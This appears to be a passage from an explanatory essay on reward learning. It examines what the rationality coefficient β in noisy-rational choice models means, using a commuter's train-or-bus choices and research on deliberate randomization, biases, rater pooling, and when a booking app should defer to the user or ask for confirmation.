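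Raw values of β from different tasks are much harder to compare, because the number of options, the model and the unit may all differ. A better comparison uses a measure that means the same thing in both tasks, such as the share of the available prize money a person earns. If the commuter earns 95% when she compares paths but only 60% when she demonstrates them, she falls further short of the best result in demonstrations, whatever the two values of β are. Data from other people doing both tasks would be needed to determine whether the difference comes from her or from the controls.

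## Are inconsistent choices mistakes?

On the noise reading, the commuter's 30 bus rides were random slips. But she might make the same mistake repeatedly, for example because she always expects the bus to be on time. More data wouldn't average out such a systematic error. Or she might want to vary her journey, in which case taking the bus was not a mistake.

### Varying on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries. In some pairs, one lottery was plainly worse because it never gave better odds of winning any given amount. In others, one lottery was clearly more attractive. In four "hard" pairs, neither lottery was obviously better. For example, one pair set an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a lottery paying between 32 and 56 tokens.

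At first, each pair came up several times without warning, with other questions in between. Later, seven of the ten pairs came up three times in a row, and the experimenters announced the repeats. They paid each student for only one randomly selected choice from these rounds, so students couldn't spread their risk by collecting winnings from several lotteries. Students saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn anything by trying different lotteries. The table gives the share of students who changed their answer at least once.

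| Type of pair | Repeats far apart | Repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery plainly worse | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly more attractive | 3% | 6% |
| No obvious winner | 90% | 70% |

The noise reading could explain even the changes between consecutive questions if people make a fresh error each time they choose. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule this out. But students took a median of 7 seconds over a hard pair the first time and only 2 seconds over each repeat, about as long as they needed to move the mouse, so they probably weren't working out the answer again. They weren't clicking carelessly either, because none of them picked the plainly worse lottery in these rounds.

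Some students even paid to randomize. In one round for each pair of lotteries, they could give up a token worth 5 cents to have the computer toss a coin between the two, and 29% did so at least once. The experimenters later asked students why they had changed their answers between consecutive repeats. Two assistants sorted the replies and agreed on how to classify 52 students who had changed answers. Of these, 79% said they had done it on purpose, 12% said they had changed their minds, and none called it a mistake. These reasons fit the response times and the coin tosses, though people may invent reasons after the fact.

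Half of another 26 students also changed their answers when the stakes were ten times as high. So did 34% of 47 students who chose between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 who chose how to divide money between themselves and two others. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews evidence from several kinds of decision and reports that people who like to randomize in one kind tend to do so in others.

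Near-indifference doesn't explain these results well. In one pair, where one lottery was plainly worse, the average payoffs differed by just half a token, yet only 6% of students changed their answers between distant repeats. In one hard pair, the average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens, and 48% of students changed their answers. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), one option stayed fixed while the other varied in value, and people could randomize between them in each question. Most participants randomized in most questions, over very large ranges of values.

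### Whether deliberate variation makes sense

A deliberate choice can still be a mistake. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." But if one of three choices is paid at random, choosing lottery A twice and lottery B once gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. In standard expected-utility theory, this mixture can't be better than choosing the better lottery all three times.

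A person who judges options by their worst case may have a good reason to choose between them at random. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a model in which someone has several ways of valuing outcomes and uses the most pessimistic result. As a simplified example, suppose the commuter can't decide whether speed or comfort matters more. If speed matters more, the train is worth £6 to her and the bus £2, and if comfort matters more, the values are reversed. Either option alone could be worth only £2, but a coin toss between them is worth £4 on average whichever matters more.

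A learner that used the noisy-rational model would misinterpret this coin toss. It would infer a utility gap of zero from the even split and conclude that she doesn't care which option she takes. In fact, she varies her journey because she cares a lot about both speed and comfort.

### Valuing the ability to choose

People may also value being able to choose, regardless of what they end up with. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the noisy-rational rule for artificial agents from a similar idea. In standard decision theory, a lottery is worth the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Pitis applies this principle to chance events but not to the agent's own choices, because an agent that chooses for itself can still adapt.

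Suppose β is 1, the train is worth 0.85 to the commuter and the bus is worth 0. A lottery that put her on the train on 70% of mornings would be worth 0.60. Choosing for herself with the same probabilities would be worth 1.21 in Pitis's theory. The difference of 0.61 is the entropy of her choices divided by β:

value of choosing = Σ pᵢuᵢ + entropy / β = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × uᵢ)

The derivation needs at least three options and makes several assumptions:

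- The odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values.
- The probability of an option depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that option disappeared.
- Better options are more probable, and improving an option never makes the whole choice less valuable.

Let ψ(d) be the odds between two options whose values differ by d. The odds of the train over the bicycle equal the odds of the train over the bus times the odds of the bus over the bicycle, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing function with this property is exp(βd) with a positive β, which gives the noisy-rational rule. Pitis then shows that removing an option with probability p must reduce the value of the choice by −(1/β) × ln(1 − p). Removing the bus reduces it by −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, from 1.21 with both options to 0.85 with only the train. Adding up these reductions, one option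 at a time, gives the formula for the value of choosing.

In this theory, a lower β means the agent puts a higher value on being able to choose. The commuter isn't making a mistake on the mornings she takes the bus, because her choice probabilities maximize the average value of her journeys plus the entropy term.

But the theory doesn't explain why she would ever take the bus. She could take the train every morning and still be free to change her mind. The assumption that better options are more probable rules this out, because if she always took the best of three options, the second-best would be no more probable than the worst. Pitis also accepts that the first two assumptions don't suit similar options. A second, identical bus would raise the value of her choice by 0.26, although it gives her nothing new to choose.

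Pitis presents the assumptions as a guide to designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. So the derivation shows that an agent could have a coherent reason to follow the rule, but it isn't evidence that people follow it for that reason.

### Trying things out

Exploration is a more familiar reason to vary one's choices, and Pitis lists it among the usual justifications for agents that choose at random. Suppose a new bus route opens, and the commuter thinks there is a 20% chance that it is better than the train by 2 units and an 80% chance that it is worse by 1. Trying it once reduces her expected utility by 0.4 units. But if she would learn from one ride which is better and has ten more journeys to make, the information is worth 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4 units. A learner that ignored the value of this information would take the ride as evidence that she already prefers the bus.

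Exploration should become less common as she learns, unless the service keeps changing. It therefore explains a newcomer's first few bus rides better than the thirtieth ride of someone who knows the route well. It can't explain the lottery results, because the students received no feedback.

### Biases that a fitted coefficient can absorb

Systematic errors are a problem for the noisy-rational model because they recur in the same direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests whether fitting β can compensate for them. It uses simulated people who moved around a grid of coloured cells, each with one of three biases:

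- Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- Extremes-driven people judged a route mainly by its best moment.
- Over-optimistic people overestimated the probability of good outcomes. In the formula for this bias, each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(τ × its value) and then rescaled. With τ at 2, a bus with an even chance of being on time would seem 88% likely to be on time, if punctuality is worth one unit.

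The demonstrators all then applied the noisy-rational rule to their distorted values, with β set to 1. One learner assumed a β of 1, another fitted β using calibration tasks, and a third was given the exact form of the bias. The paper compares how much reward each learner would lose by acting on what it inferred from the demonstrations.

Fitting β reduced the loss for short-sighted and extremes-driven people but not for over-optimistic ones. Even where it helped, the learner that modeled the bias often did much better.

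One reason for the difference is that β carried over from the calibration tasks better for short-sighted people, whose best-fitting β was about the same whatever they were trying to achieve. The best-fitting β for over-optimistic people changed with the reward function, so a value from one task was a poor guide to the next. When their optimism was extreme, the noisy-rational model couldn't reproduce their behaviour well with any of the reward functions tested.

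The model could closely reproduce the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, and their β was stable. But almost every reward function fitted their behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify which one they were pursuing.

### Habits instead of separate choices

The noisy-rational model also does not predict that people will repeat their errors. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. The learner knows that route B is best, yet sees her take route A four days in a row. If her reward function and β are fixed, the noisy-rational model still predicts that she will probably take route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

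Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the rule to policies. A policy specifies how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. Its initial probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward), so policies with higher expected reward start out more likely. The learner then updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does.

Suppose the commuter has one of two habits: taking the train on 90% of mornings or taking the bus on 90%. The train's reward is one unit higher than the bus's, and β, which multiplies the average reward per morning, is 1. Before any choices are observed, the learner assigns the train habit a probability of 69%. After four bus rides in a row, it assigns the bus habit a probability close to 100% and predicts another bus ride with a probability of 90%. The ordinary model would still predict the train with a probability of 73%.

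Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook soup together. The ordinary noisy-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new model did almost as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens. It needed no such recordings and adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

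Artificial partners trained for the game with the new model generally scored higher than those trained with the ordinary one, but the test used a simulated human player. Giving the partners a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, so adapting to individual habits doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

The model succeeds partly because it assumes that people tend to act consistently. Before considering rewards, Laidlaw and Dragan gave more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. With less of this weighting, past actions were less useful for predicting future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan also gave the model the game's real objective, which a learner trying to infer preferences doesn't have.

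### Adjusting the coefficient for biased answers

Horter and colleagues try to detect errors directly in the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. One example is the well-known puzzle about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A learner that treated such answers as correct would train a chatbot to make the same mistake.

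Their method uses a language model as a judge. It estimates the probability D that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and each comparison then gets its own coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how much suspected bias the method allows, and k sets how sharply β falls around that threshold. β is closer to 1 for answers that look sound and closer to 0 for answers that look biased, which therefore have little influence.

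Horter and colleagues argue that a single fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise, although biases depend on the situation and push answers in a particular direction. For example, if raters choose the biased answer three times out of four, a learner with a fixed β will score the correct answer lower by (ln 3)/β. Changing β changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so the biased answer always scores higher.

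With separate coefficients, the correct answer can end up with the higher score. If the two answers start with equal scores, each choice moves the scores in proportion to its β. One correct choice therefore outweighs three biased ones only if its β is more than three times theirs.

They also argue against setting β by the question alone. Someone with statistical training may answer the Linda puzzle correctly, so giving every answer to a tricky question a low β would throw away useful evidence.

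They tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. In the training data, biased answers won three times as often as correct ones. After training with their method, a language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before. With any of the fixed values they tried, or with random ones, it answered correctly about 1.7% of the time. When biased answers won five times as often, the model trained with their method still answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

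These results depend on the judge. The improvement over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues had checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where it was systematically wrong.

Horter and colleagues constructed the biased choices themselves instead of collecting them from people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real raters' errors. The questions also had a designated best answer, unlike the commuter's choice between train and bus. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer may be paternalistic. They defend their method by arguing that it intervenes only where psychologists have found that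 people choose less rationally.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

A learner without a judge or a known objective cannot work out both what the commuter wants and what mistakes she makes just by watching her, unless it makes further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the result holds even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

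They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and limitations. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The commuter's record therefore fits each of these descriptions:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
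- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three descriptions above, because they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits her behaviour must be able to generate it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The three descriptions add very little to that length. The exact lengths depend on the programming language, but the result holds in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

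Simplicity also can't tell the learner whether she wants something or its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the same behaviour and makes the program only slightly longer. The noisy-rational model has this symmetry too:

exp((−β) × (−uᵢ)) = exp(β × uᵢ)

A commuter with a β of 0.85 who prefers the train by one unit makes the same choices as one with a β of −0.85 who prefers the bus by one unit. Learners avoid this ambiguity by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people choose what is better for them more often than not.

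Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify her biases in detail. They call this a conjecture and don't prove it. Even if it is wrong, the realistic account is still about as simple as its reverse.

### Assumptions that would separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They think people share such assumptions, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. One such assumption is that β is positive. Assuming the whole noisy-rational model would settle much more, but they consider that assumption too strong because the model leaves out systematic errors.

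A calibration task depends on a different assumption, that people make the same kinds of errors when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing a reward the learner knows. The simulated optimists show how this assumption can fail. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method for separating bias from precision assumes that errors differ between people. Horter and colleagues' method assumes that the judge can recognize a biased answer.

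The learner could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She stays in the game, either because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confidence that he will probably win. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. To use this evidence, the learner would have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, Bob and her chance of winning, and finding that out also requires assumptions.

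A learner could also rely on the commuter's own opinion and assume that a bus ride was a mistake if she says she regrets it. But her regret may depend on which arguments she has heard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants sometimes changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one answer.

### What repeating a question can show

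If someone is asked the same question several times in a row and her answers differ, changes in omitted features such as the weather are an unlikely explanation. But a few repeats can miss a lot of variation. Someone who chooses the train 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer three times in a row with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%.

Someone who gives different answers to the same question hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The students who alternated between lotteries to spread their risk could have given the same answers as someone choosing at random. Agranov and Ortoleva used response times and stated reasons to help tell the two apart.

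Identical answers don't show that a person is right, either, as the commuter with the old timetable illustrates. A more informative test would change what the person knows between repeats. If the commuter switched to the train after seeing the current timetable, this would suggest her earlier choice was a mistake by her own standards. If she still took the bus, she might have a good reason or be making some other mistake that the timetable doesn't correct.

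## What a learner should conclude from erratic choices

The commuter's app has to book tickets before it has determined why she took the bus on 30 of 100 mornings. What the app should infer from those rides and what it should find out next depend on how we interpret β.

| Reading | What the 30 bus rides say about her preference | How much weight they deserve | What to predict in a new setting | What to ask next |
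|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | She prefers the train and misjudged the bus | Some, as weak evidence against the train | A similar β if the choice takes as much reasoning | The same question again, in the same conditions |
| Skill | She may not have known which was better | Less for rides from before she knew both services | A lower β for unfamiliar choices | A question with a known right answer |
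| Effort | The difference wasn't worth more thought, or she followed a habit | Less for rushed mornings | A lower β when she is in a hurry | The same question, with more time |
| The chooser's confidence | She was unsure on those mornings | Less for choices she felt unsure about | More variation where she feels unsure | How sure she is |
| The learner's confidence | Little, until the app knows why its model fits badly | Little as evidence about her, a lot as evidence about the model | A wide range of behaviour | What mattered to her that morning |
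| Unit of utility | The bus is almost as good, compared with other things she cares about | Full weight | The same trade-offs between features | How much she would pay to take the train |
| Omitted features | She prefers the bus in some circumstances | Full weight in those circumstances | More bus rides where those circumstances are common | Whether it was raining |

If she is new to town, some early rides may have been experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the noisy-rational model could represent exploration if β grew without limit over time. Her most recent choices would then be the best evidence of what she wants.

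### Should the app book the train every morning?

Suppose all the bus rides are noise and β is 1, so the train is better for her by 0.85 units. Booking it every day changes nothing on the 70 mornings when she would have taken it anyway, and gains her 0.85 on each of the other 30:

gain per morning = 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25

If β were 0.5, the same record would imply a gap of 1.7 and a gain of 0.51. If β were 2, the gain would be 0.13. The gain is positive in every case, so as long as booking is free, the app can make this decision without a value for β.

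Now suppose the weather matters, as in the earlier example where half the mornings are wet. With β still at 1, the train is better by 2.94 on dry mornings, when she takes the bus 5% of the time. The bus is better by 0.20 on wet mornings, when she takes it 55% of the time. Booking the train every day would change her average utility as follows:

- dry mornings: 0.05 × 2.94 ≈ +0.15
- wet mornings: 0.55 × (−0.20) ≈ −0.11
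- all mornings: about +0.02

Almost all of the benefit is gone, and she is worse off whenever it rains. An app with accurate weather data could book the train on dry mornings and the bus on wet ones, and the average gain would be about 0.12.

This calculation still counts her remaining inconsistency as error. If she had a good reason for every ride, the app would do harm. If the daily fluctuations in the noise derivation are real changes in what each journey is worth to her, she would average 1.21 units by choosing for herself and 0.85 by always taking the train, omitting a constant common to both figures. Always taking the train would therefore lose her 0.36 units per morning. Pitis's theory gives the same loss if she values having the choice. Someone who varies her journey because she can't decide between speed and comfort would also lose something she wants.

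The same 100 mornings are therefore compatible with a gain of 0.25 or a loss of 0.36. If these were the only two possibilities, the app should book the train only if it assigned noise a probability of at least 58%.

### Why a high assumed β is riskier

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* advises learners who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. The reason lies in how much each choice counts against a hypothesis about what the chooser wants, which statisticians measure as the negative logarithm of the choice's probability under that hypothesis. In a comparison between two options, a correct choice counts against the true reward by at most ln 2, about 0.69, whatever β the learner assumes. The penalty for a mistake has no upper limit, because it is roughly β times the reward gap between the options when that product is large.

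Suppose a person with a β of 1 answers 56 questions, each with a gap of 4 units, and gets one wrong, which is about what the model predicts. The learner compares the true reward with the hypothesis that she is indifferent, under which every answer has a probability of 50%. The hypothesis with the smaller total penalty fits her answers better.

| Assumed β | Penalty for each correct answer | Penalty for the mistake | Total for the true reward | Total for indifference |
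|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 29.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 |

A learner still finds the true reward more likely when it assumes a β ten times too low, but if it assumes a β ten times too high, it concludes from a single mistake that the person doesn't care about the outcome.

The three propositions supporting the paper's advice need some qualification. According to Proposition 1, if a person always chooses optimally, her true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β. The printed proof maximizes only the numerator of the choice rule and leaves out the sum in the denominator. The claim fails once the sum is restored. For example, if the true reward gap between two options is 1 and the assumed β is 1, the true reward gives her choice a probability of 73%, but a reward twice as large gives it 88%.

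The paper's experiments exclude this kind of rescaling because they use only reward functions whose weight vectors have a length of 1. The proposition still fails under this restriction. Suppose the commuter gives speed a weight of 0.6 and comfort a weight of 0.8, and picks a journey with one unit of comfort over one with one unit of speed. At a β of 1, her true weights give this choice a probability of 55%. Weights of −0.71 for speed and 0.71 for comfort have the same vector length and give the choice a probability of 80%, although they imply that she dislikes speed.

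When a person chooses her best option, the true reward gives that choice at least the probability that random guessing would. If she always chooses the best option, no options tie for best, and the learner can rescale rewards, then large enough multiples of the true reward make the predicted probability of her choices as close to 1 as one likes, at any positive β. The learner can then find a reward that ranks her options correctly, but other rewards may fit equally well, and it can't tell how strong her preferences are.

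According to Proposition 2, the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. Its proof compares a β of zero with the infinite limit, and confidence doesn't always rise steadily in between. Suppose the app assigns equal probability to the train being better by 0.1 and by 10. After one train ride, the probability of the larger gap is 50% if the app assumes a β of zero, 66% if it assumes 1, and almost exactly 50% if it assumes a very large value.

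The proof of Proposition 3 shows that after a suboptimal choice, an upper bound on the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proposition is stated for the likelihood itself, but with three or more options the likelihood can rise before it falls, as Helzner's result about second-best options implies. Because of the bound, a large enough β will still make the true reward look very unlikely after one mistake.

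### Evidence for the asymmetry, and an exception

In the paper's simulations, assuming too low a β made the inferred rewards less accurate but hardly affected how much reward the learner lost by acting on them. An app that only has to pick the better journey could tolerate this error, but one that has to decide whether the train is worth an extra £3 might need more accurate values.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the asymmetry with a newer method that estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They picked four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in small grid worlds. They then trained the learner with every combination of true and assumed β, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. Finally, they compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator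 gave to the best action in situations the learner hadn't seen.

With few demonstrations, the learner did best when its β was set too low. Overall, Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating β appears better than overestimating it. The simulated demonstrators followed the noisy-rational rule, so only β was wrong in the test, and the results don't cover cases where the model also omits something that affects choices, such as the weather.

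The asymmetry depends on the learner having some fixed idea of how large rewards should be. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without one, a wrong β is equivalent to rescaling the reward, as the scaling identity implies.

But the paper also caps the size of rewards, and underestimating β can then cause trouble. An app that assumes a β of 0.2 would need a reward gap of 4.25 to match the commuter's behaviour. If it allowed gaps of at most 2, it could never predict the train on more than 60% of mornings, however many train mornings it observed.

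### When a low β hides a reason

A low β keeps the app from inferring too much from each ride, but it also makes the bus rides look normal. Suppose the app assumes that the train is better by one unit. With a β of 3, it predicts about 5 bus rides in 100 mornings, so 30 would be a clear sign that something was wrong with its model. With a β of 0.2, it predicts about 45, so 30 would give no reason to look for a missing feature.

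The app can avoid this by treating a low estimate of β as a warning, as Bobu and colleagues suggest. Their other option, discarding choices that no objective explains, would be a mistake here because the bus rides contain the evidence about the weather. The app could give the rides little weight for now but keep their dates.

Lowering β only for surprising choices is riskier than lowering it for all of them. Horter and colleagues do this for answers that a language model flags as possibly affected by cognitive bias. Suppose a language model with no weather data flags the bus rides, and each gets a β of 0.1 while each train ride keeps a β of 1. The gap that best fits her record rises from 0.85 to about 3.7, which implies that she prefers the train 97% or 98% of the time, because the app has discounted the evidence against that preference. The method can work when the language model recognizes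 real errors, as it often did in their experiments, but here it would lead the app to infer a strong preference for the train because the weather was left out.

### Pooling people who differ in consistency

Learners that combine many people's choices usually assume the same β for everyone. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater her own utilities but all raters the same amount of noise, then trains one reward model on their average choice probabilities. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also averages choice probabilities over people with different rewards.

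If people differ in β, those who choose more consistently have more influence on the learned reward. Suppose the commuter prefers the train by 2 units and has a β of 0.5, while her colleague prefers the bus by 1 unit and has a β of 3. She takes the train 73% of the time and he takes it 5% of the time, for an average of 39%. A reward model with β set to 1 would assign the bus 0.45 units more reward than the train, although the train would give the two of them more total utility. If both had a β of 1, the average would be 57% and the model would assign the train more reward.

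The effect is larger if the learner adds up utilities fitted separately for each person, as in the earlier subsidy example. Averaging probabilities at least limits his influence, because he can't choose the bus more than 100% of the time.

Giving consistent people more influence is justified when everyone is trying to report the same thing. If the commuter and her colleague were both judging which of two trains was faster, his more consistent answers would be better evidence than hers. It is also harmless if the learner only has to predict how a similar group will choose. It isn't justified when people want different things, because the colleague's consistency doesn't make his needs more important than hers. Even when they want the same thing, it can backfire if he is consistently wrong.

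*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines whether raters of chatbot replies all measure the same quantity by comparing labels from ordinary online workers with labels from subject experts. On two datasets, both groups' labels ranked the AI models in the same order, but the paper predicts that the rankings will differ once they include more than a handful of models. On individual items, three AI judges agreed with the workers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Pooled labels may therefore be good enough to rank a few models, but the individual labels used to train reward models still depend on who gave them.

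*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the reward models it tested produced similar reward gaps between replies whether raters agreed or disagreed about them, even when the training data included every rater's answer. A developer therefore could not use small reward gaps from these models to detect disagreement.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring each rater's consistency directly, by checking whether their answers change over time, or when the question is reworded or the options are reordered. A developer could then give less weight to inconsistent raters and distinguish their inconsistency from disagreement between consistent raters. These checks are more informative than a single β, but the check over time would count the commuter as unreliable if she were asked once on a dry day and once on a wet one.

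### Choosing the next question

The most useful question is one whose answer could change what the app does. The commuter gains from the train whether she is noisy or nearly indifferent, though the size of the gain differs. But if she has good reasons for taking the bus, the train can leave her worse off. If noise and good reasons are equally likely, finding out which is true is worth about 0.13 units per morning, because the app could then book the train only when it helps.

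The learner may be able to find out whether the weather affects her choices without asking her. If half of all mornings are wet and the weather has no effect, about 15 of the 30 bus rides should fall on wet mornings. In the weather example, 27 or 28 of them should. The learner could easily tell these possibilities apart using old weather reports, but couldn't rule out that rain makes her misjudge the bus.

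Asking her to choose again on the same morning does little to distinguish independent noise from the weather example. Her two answers would differ 42% of the time under independent noise and 30% of the time in the weather example, where she is also inconsistent in the rain. The app would need more than 100 repeats to tell these rates apart reliably, and she would probably remember her first answer. Repeats are much more useful for testing whether the weather explains all the variation in her choices, because if it does, her answers should never differ.

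Raising the stakes can distinguish some explanations of her choices, depending on how the app raises them. Doubling the gap would raise her share of train rides from 70% to about 84% whether she is noisy or nearly indifferent, as long as β stays the same. If her share stayed at 70%, that would suggest a fixed capacity for thinking. Adding a fixed amount, such as £1, to the train fare would distinguish noise from near-indifference, as in the earlier comparison with her colleague.

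Asking how strong her preference is may also help, although the problems with rating scales described earlier apply. Asking whether she would mind taking the train every day is a more direct way to find out if she wants variety.

The best form of question depends on β too. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low, even though β was the same for both. A person giving a demonstration can choose among many courses of behaviour, most of which may reveal little about her preferences, and if her β is low she will often pick one of those. A comparison can limit her to two options selected so that her choice between them would reveal what the learner needs to know.

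A wrong β can therefore lead the learner to ask the wrong question and misread the answer. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, but the learner assumed 1 for both. Correcting β greatly improved the choice of questions. When the learner overestimated β for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, correcting it mattered more for interpreting the answers.

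### When to defer to the commuter

The app could also leave the decision to her, but then it would never prevent a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) uses the term "autonomy advantage" for the extra reward a robot achieves over following a person's orders, which can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. If her bus rides are noise, always booking the train has an autonomy advantage of 0.25 units. If she has good reasons for them, disobeying her loses 0.36 units.

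Asking for confirmation is a compromise. Suppose the app asks if she is sure whenever she picks the bus, and she thinks again. If her errors are independent, she confirms 30% of her bus choices, so her bus rides fall from 30% to 9% of mornings, a gain of 0.21 × 0.85 ≈ 0.18. If she has a good reason to take the bus that morning, she confirms and loses only the time it takes to answer.

| Explanation of the bus rides | Always book the train | Ask her to confirm the bus |
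|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| Weather, with some noise | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| A good reason every time | −0.36 | 0 |

Asking the commuter to confirm her choice gives up some of the benefit under the noise reading, but avoids the loss if she has reasons for it. It also interrupts her on 30 mornings in 100, so under the noise reading it is worthwhile only if each interruption makes her worse off by less than about 0.6 units. Confirmation works less well for persistent errors. A commuter with an old timetable will confirm the bus every time, so the app should show her the current timetable along with the question.

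According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot that allows for human mistakes has a reason to ask for confirmation, while one that ignores them does not. The paper also predicts that the first robot will commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The commuter's app could promise to book the bus whenever she confirms it. She could then rely on shelter from the rain, even if the app never infers why she wants the bus.
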